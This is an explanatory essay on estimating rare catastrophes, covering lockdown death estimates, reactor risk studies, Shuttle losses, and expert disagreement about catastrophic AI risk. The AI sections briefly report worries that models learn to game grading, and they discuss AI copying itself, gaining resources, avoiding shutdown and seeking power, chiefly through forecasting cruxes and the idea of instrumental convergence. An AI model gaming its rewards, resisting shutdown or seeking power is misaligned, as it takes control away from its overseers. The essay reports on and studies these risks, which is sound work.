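Estimates of the lives saved by lockdowns differ mainly because researchers compare lockdowns with different alternatives. In June 2020 Imperial researchers estimated in *Nature* that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May, compared with an epidemic in which people did not change their behavior at all. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed studies that compared stricter with milder policies, and concluded in 2023 that the lockdowns of spring 2020 had reduced Covid-19 deaths by only about 3%. They left out studies based on epidemic models, which critics considered a serious omission. The true effect of the orders, beyond what people would have done anyway, probably lies between these figures and must have varied between countries.

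The economic case for lockdowns depends heavily on how many deaths they prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that each prevented death saves ten years of life and that a government values a year at £60,000. Preventing 400,000 deaths would then be worth £240 billion, and preventing 20,000 would be worth £12 billion. British national output fell by roughly £200 billion in 2020, so the first figure might justify the restrictions on economic grounds alone, while the second would be far too small. But fear of the virus also caused some of the lost output, so calculating the cost of lockdowns requires an estimate of how much output would have fallen without them.

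The government never did this calculation properly. The Inquiry found that no economic body had a role like the one the scientific advisers had on health. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, testified that the overall cost of lockdown could not be meaningfully modeled because so much about the virus and people's behavior was unknown. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, thought the Treasury's analysis was poor. Ioannidis had asked for data on the harms of lockdown in March 2020, and more than a year into the pandemic ministers still had no agreed estimate.

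Hallett said the Inquiry does not advocate national lockdowns, and listed their harms, including lost schooling, delayed diagnoses and worse mental health. In the Inquiry's view, the restrictions became unavoidable only because governments had acted too late, and faster action might have shortened the first lockdown or made it unnecessary. UnHerd (2025) published a rebuttal the day after the report came out, accusing the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. Even if people agreed on that research, they would still have to decide how many months of a child's schooling they would give up to prevent one death at age 80.

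## Reactor meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses: estimating accidents that had not yet happened

In the early 1970s, analysts who wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor would melt down had no record like the weekly death counts in the Covid-19 disputes, because no reactor of the usual commercial type had ever melted down.

Engineers had kept reactors safe by following design rules. They used their judgment to pick the worst accident they considered credible, typically the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and required backup systems that could cope with it. A 1957 US government study estimated that a bad accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according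 to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of the parts and steps involved. Bell Laboratories engineers devised its main tool, the fault tree, in the early 1960s to find the ways a Minuteman missile might launch by accident.

In 1972 the AEC brought in Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply the method to reactors. He was an expert in the field, so the outside contribution was mainly the method. Some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975.

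### A small fault tree

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one valve that both pumps need. An analyst starts from the failure, "no emergency cooling", and works backward to its causes. If the failure requires all of a set of causes, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

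1. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, so both fail once in 100 × 100, or 10,000.
2. The valve sticks once in 10,000 attempts.
3. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, which happens 2 times in 10,000.

An event tree works forward from a first mishap. If a pipe leaks once in 100 years and only this system, which has a 0.0002 chance of failing, can then prevent a meltdown, the chance of a meltdown is 0.01 × 0.0002, or 2 in a million per year.

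The first step assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a technician filling both with the wrong oil. Both pumps then fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the chance of a meltdown rises sixfold, to about 12 in a million. Adding a third pump hardly helps, because shared causes still disable all three about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas multiplying the individual failure rates would give one in a million.

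### The Reactor Safety Study

Rasmussen's work appeared as the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its document number, WASH-1400. Sixty people worked on it for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. They analyzed two reactors in detail, one of each common American type, and traced thousands of possible accident sequences. They took failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves from the records of nuclear plants and other industries, and relied on engineers' judgment where there were no records.

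The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It said the true per-reactor figure could be five times higher or lower, between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the worst case required the largest release of radioactivity, the worst weather and a wind blowing toward a crowded area. It put the chances of these at under 10%, under 10% and under 1% respectively, so fewer than 1 meltdown in 10,000 would combine all three. The worst accident it calculated would kill about 3,300 people soon afterward and had a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. Its summary told the public that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

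The team also checked its core-melt figure of 1 in 20,000 against experience. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000. Only the remaining factor of 20 depended on the calculation, so the core-melt figure is much easier to defend than the one in a billion.

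### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the committee overseeing nuclear power, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, and they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

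Lewis and colleagues' best example is a shared cause of failure. A reactor stops its chain reaction by inserting control rods, and Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one rod failure in 100 has a cause that affects every rod, all three fail once in a million. The team could not say which figure was nearer the truth, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two is one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

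Operating experience provided a check on the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system. In 659 reactor-years there had been one failure of the whole system, which staff at an American-designed reactor in Germany discovered during a test. With monthly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system is broken when it is needed is therefore 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

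Other errors overstated the risk. The study gave almost no credit for operators' ability to improvise. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems at once, and the operators improvised to keep the core covered with water. Lewis and his colleagues could not weigh errors like this one against the risks the study had neglected, which included fires and earthquakes. In a television interview for *Nuclear Reactors*, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

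One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident of an accident rate far below the limit set by experience. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

In a policy statement of January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It ordered its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study. The same statement supported wider use of the method in regulation, though people often remember it as a rejection of the whole study.

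### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor pressure and then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

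The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. A regulator who used only the study's ranking of dangers and ignored its numbers would have been better prepared than one who trusted the summary.

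The study still did not predict this accident. It analyzed in detail only one reactor of the same general type, from a different manufacturer, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island opened much more readily. The team had also concentrated on steps that operators might forget, while the operators at Three Mile Island deliberately turned down a cooling system that was working. There had been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor. The operators there also cut back the cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so the core survived.

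By March 1979 American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown by then was about 2% if the study's central figure was right, and about 10% at the top of its range. So the accident was good evidence for a higher rate, though it could not show how much higher.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's central figure implies about one meltdown. There have been three such accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. People who compare the prediction with the record disagree about what to count.

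| What to count | Meltdowns | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Melted reactors, without Chernobyl | 4 | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted reactors, with four early partial melts | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

Defenders of the study would leave out Chernobyl, because no Western country used that unstable design. They would also leave out the early partial melts, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, because these damaged only a small part of the fuel in unusual reactors. Critics reply that any technology will look safe if people exclude each accident afterward for a reason specific to it. This is a dispute about the reference class. The defenders have a good case if the question is whether Rasmussen's team was right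 about American reactors of the 1970s, but someone living near a reactor of another design needs the wider count.

At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the emergency power at all three reactors that melted down, so counting them as three independent meltdowns repeats the error of multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities. Counting accidents rather than meltdowns is a fairer test of the prediction. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years.

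Most of the counts give a rate two to five times the study's central figure but inside its stated range. That is impressive for an estimate made before any such accident had happened, although three accidents are too few to show whether the range was wide enough.

The study's strongest defenders fared much worse against the actual record. After the Lewis review, consultants to the electricity industry argued in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the core-melt estimate was most likely 12 times too high. That implies a rate of roughly 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, or about 0.1 expected meltdowns in the whole history of nuclear power. The consultants did accept that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

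Owners changed their plants after each accident, so past rates may overstate the present danger. No reactor has melted down since 2011, over roughly 6,500 reactor-years of operation. But even at a rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in that time, so the record is only weak evidence of improvement.

### Scoring near-misses

If engineers learned only from meltdowns, they would get feedback about once every 15 years. Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyze accident precursors, events that could have led to a meltdown if more had gone wrong, and the NRC started a program for this in 1979. Its analysts take a real event and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They count the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant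 precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a frequent critic of the industry, also describes this use of risk models, with a broken emergency pump as an example. In the small plant above, suppose inspectors find that one pump has been broken for five weeks, a tenth of a year. The chance of a pipe leak in that time was 1 in 1,000. If the second pump had its usual 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of a meltdown was about 1 in 100,000, so the event counts as a precursor.

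The inspectors also need to know why the pump broke. If the cause is unknown, there is a one in ten chance that it affected both pumps, and the score rises about tenfold. The staff can lower the score again by showing that the second pump was in good order.

The first analysis covered 1969 to 1979, including the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and put the rate of severe core damage at roughly 2 to 4 per 1,000 reactor-years, far above Rasmussen's figure. Industry analysts thought this much too high. Three Mile Island accounted for a large part of the total, so the estimate was not independent of that accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

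The scores depend on the same kind of model that Lewis and colleagues criticized, so they cannot prove the model is right. But they give engineers frequent feedback, which Kahneman and Klein thought good judgment requires, and they can reveal an accident sequence that the model's builders left out.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA could have used fault trees to estimate the probability of an accident, but largely chose not to. By most accounts, a contractor in the 1960s had put the chance of landing people on the moon and returning them safely at under 5%. Apollo then landed on six of its seven attempts and brought every crew home. This record gave NASA's managers some reason to distrust such estimates, and for the Shuttle they relied mainly on listing critical parts and reviewing each one.

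On January 28, 1986, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight, *Challenger* broke apart after launch and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, but cold weather had stiffened both.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

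The failure rate of earlier rockets supported the engineers. The range safety officer, whose job was to destroy any rocket that veered off course, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each meant a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight. A 1983 review for the US Air Force also used the record of earlier rockets, and put the risk from the boosters at around 1 in 100 or worse.

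NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so its reliability had to be much higher. But needing high reliability was not evidence that the Shuttle had it. Their better argument was that old unmanned rockets were a poor reference class, but for NASA's estimate to be right, the care taken with a crewed vehicle would have had to make it a thousand times safer. Engineers had also seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights. Managers were reassured because those flights returned safely, whereas a precursor program would have scored each as a near-miss.

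Before the accident, the flight record gave little reason to favor either estimate. An observer who at first thought the engineers' and managers' figures equally likely to be right would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. The loss on the 25th would have raised that to 99.9%.

*Columbia* broke up on its return in 2003, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA was by then using probabilistic risk assessment, and had generally estimated the risk at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 250. Those estimates included little risk from such foam damage, although foam had fallen on many earlier flights. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights through 2011 ended in disaster, a rate of 1 in 68. With only two losses, the average risk could have been anywhere from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 550.

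Near the end of the program, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of earlier flights, including dangers discovered since. They put it at around 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. If that is right, the engineers in 1986 were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten. At a risk of 1 in 10, two or three losses would be expected in the first 25 flights. There was one, and the chance of having no more than one at that risk was about 27%, so the record does not confirm or contradict the recalculation.

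### The rarest accidents

Practice changed in both fields. The NRC now combines probabilistic risk assessment with engineering judgment in many of its decisions, according to an NRC fact sheet. In 1988 it asked the owners of every American plant to look for weaknesses, and most used probabilistic risk assessment to do so. The changes often cost little. Rasmussen's team had traced the largest part of the meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem that owners had fixed by the time Lewis and colleagues reported.

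The rough risks are now known well enough that few people would defend a meltdown rate of one in a million or the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, but estimates for accidents that need several unlikely failures at once are still disputed. The NRC ordered an outside peer review of its successor to WASH-1400, a study of five American plants (NRC review, foreword). The study included newly recognized dangers, such as leaks from the seals of the main cooling pumps. It warned readers to view core-damage rates below 1 in 100,000 with caution, because it might have left something out (NRC).

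Estimates of very rare accidents cannot soon be checked against experience. Rasmussen's team put the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people quickly at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have one such accident every 200,000 years or more, on average. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have a similar problem, and they lack the failure records for individual parts that Rasmussen's team could use.

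## Who disagrees about catastrophic AI risk, and by how much

The experts are harder to identify in the argument over whether advanced AI could kill most people or take control away from them than they were in the dispute over how often reactors melt down. Superforecasters are quantitative outsiders to AI, but AI researchers are also outsiders to the parts of the question that concern governments, armies and companies. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so nobody has had the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts needed.

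### The main positions

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while Yann LeCun has dismissed the idea as nonsense. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the same audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

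Some of the strongest warnings come from people without the usual training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, has written about the danger for more than 20 years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a former software engineer, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to take decades, because organizations adapt slowly, and think people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They worry more about accidents, misuse and concentrated power than about takeover. (They have since written a joint article with the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeover,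 on what both sides accept.)

Economists mainly ask how much AI will raise output. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise US productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. AI models were much less capable then, and a figure for the whole economy is weak evidence of what the most capable system could do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk would be worth taking if AI raised growth to 10% a year but brought a 1% chance of extinction each year. Under one common assumption about how people value extra income, the best choice in his model is to run the AI for about 40 years, at a one in three risk of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to a few percent. Two economists could therefore accept the same risk estimate and give opposite advice.

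### Surveys of AI researchers

Well-known people are a poor sample of a field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so these figures are rough. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and they answered in late 2023, before the current generation of AI agents.

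Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who already find them plausible may be more likely to study them.

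### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts and outsiders more carefully than any survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants and correct predictions of intermediate events, such as a small pandemic. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer.

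Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
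| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but it came from only 29 people. The two groups' estimates for nuclear war were much closer.

The two groups disagreed less in practice than one would expect from these numbers. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

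*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side toward the other. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Part of the gap came from different views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would arrive. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts also estimated the risk assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

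| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

The gap between superforecasters and domain experts narrows only a little when both assume the same arrival date for AGI, but it narrows much more when the forecasts extend another century. So the superforecasters seem to doubt that a disaster would happen soon more than they doubt that AGI will arrive.

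### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, so the institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Because the organizers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap between them is not evidence about the views of AI researchers in general.

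The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

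The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. So the skeptics' arguments probably explain little of even this small change.

Misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. But a few people still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and summarizing an argument is a fairly shallow test of understanding it.

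#### Looking for cruxes

Participants and staff collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly questions due to be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of an AI catastrophe given a yes. The organizers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe given a no. For example, someone might put the overall risk at 20%, the chance of a yes at 35%, and the risk given a yes at 28%. Their risk given a no must then be about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

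The organizers ranked the questions by two scores. The first measures how much an answer should change one person's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. A shocking event therefore scores low if the person thinks it almost impossible. The second measures how much an answer should shrink or widen the gap between two people's estimates. The table gives each group's median answers for some of the questions.

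| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
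| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The median person on each side would not change their risk estimate at all if the US economy grew faster or if the government required tests of AI models before release, though these are among the most discussed subjects.

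Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the five safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be far less worried too, but the median skeptic's view would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that good new evidence had appeared. Neither side trusted the other's reasoning enough to draw the same conclusion when the other side changed its mind.

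#### How much the best crux would settle

The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median result, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the score works:

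1. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 points apart.
2. If testers find these abilities, Blake's estimate rises to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30.3 points.
3. If they don't, the estimates fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.
4. Blake gives a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. An average of their odds gives 22%.
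5. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

The answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point. On the logarithmic scale the study uses to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

Nearly all of that percentage point comes from Yael, and only because the calculation uses a 22% chance of the alarming finding where Yael would use 31.5%. With Yael's own figure, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. Consistent people can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction, or they would already have moved. The expected agreement also depends on testers not finding the dangerous abilities. If they do find them, these two will be further apart than before.

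The 5% figure is a median, and the same question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between a skeptic who puts the risk at 1.1% and a concerned participant who puts it at 30%. Low starting estimates also limit how much any question can be expected to reduce disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it above 1%. Participants were also not asked what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which might change a skeptic's mind more than any one of them.

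The answers were also unstable. One question was about two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if the incidents did not happen. One person's estimate was 90% and another's 6%. Some people expected such incidents to prompt governments to act, while others saw them mainly as evidence of danger. A ranking of cruxes based on these answers is only a rough guide.

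#### Over a thousand years

The two sides disagreed less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics estimated a 90% chance that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would exist by 2100, and the concerned group estimated 88%. Both groups also estimated when AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable.

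| When one of these happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and societies to hold back from using AI. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

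Nobody can forecast 3023, so agreement about the total is weak evidence about the actual risk. But it shows that the skeptics are not dismissing AI. They mostly think there is time to notice problems and fix them, and several called even a 1% risk far too high to accept. The two sides still disagreed widely about the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction this century, which the skeptics put at 0.02% and the other side at 12%.

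### Possible explanations for the gap

#### Base rates and the burden of proof

The two groups started from different reference classes, and each group's choice favored its own answer. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of technological doom usually fail, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

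They also disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events. Skeptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, also broke it into a series of steps but still got a high number. Hadshar reports that Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that powerful, planning AI systems become feasible by 2070, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some then seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%. If each step were 20% likely, it would be 0.16%.

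Many in the concerned group turned the argument around and said that survival requires many things to go right. If four things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving. Both calculations are valid in form, but they can mislead if the steps share a cause, as the control rod failures in Rasmussen's reactor study did. A single mistake about how AI behaves could defeat several safeguards at once.

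In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no past case is similar enough to supply a base rate, and that subjective estimates are guesses expressed as numbers. This objection applies equally to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. But a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and that decision implicitly assumes some level of risk.

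#### Selection

Many of the experts came from a community that already worried about AI. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and fear of AI is common among its members. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, while 19% of the superforecasters did, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

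This probably explains only part of the gap. The large survey of conference authors did not draw its sample from effective altruism, and its median was still 5%. However, its question was broader than the tournament's, since it also covered a permanent loss of power. People may also join the movement because they already find the case for AI risk convincing.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their status mostly on short-range questions, where expecting little change is often right, and this habit could fail badly with a new technology. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, has given higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster, so a good record doesn't always go with a low estimate.

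#### Wording

The institute also surveyed the public, and the results suggest that people don't handle tiny probabilities well. Estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. In a comment on the announcement, an institute employee said the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates greatly.

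But both groups answered the same questions in the same form, so this can explain the gap only if it affected one group more than the other. It is a better reason to doubt that either number is accurate.

Estimates also depend on how disaster is defined. Christiano's post *My views on "doom"* (2023) gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover but a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future soon after building powerful AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration objected to its focus on extinction, which the reader thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The study had also asked about a milder disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of people within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics' estimate was about ten times their estimate for extinction, so part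 of their doubt was about whether AI could kill the last survivors, but the gap between the groups was wider in percentage points than it was for extinction.

#### Weak incentives

Karger and colleagues think so few participants changed their minds partly because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction and won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. In their view, people who face little risk of being proved wrong look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

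That pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable. There was no check on the skeptics' long-range estimates either.

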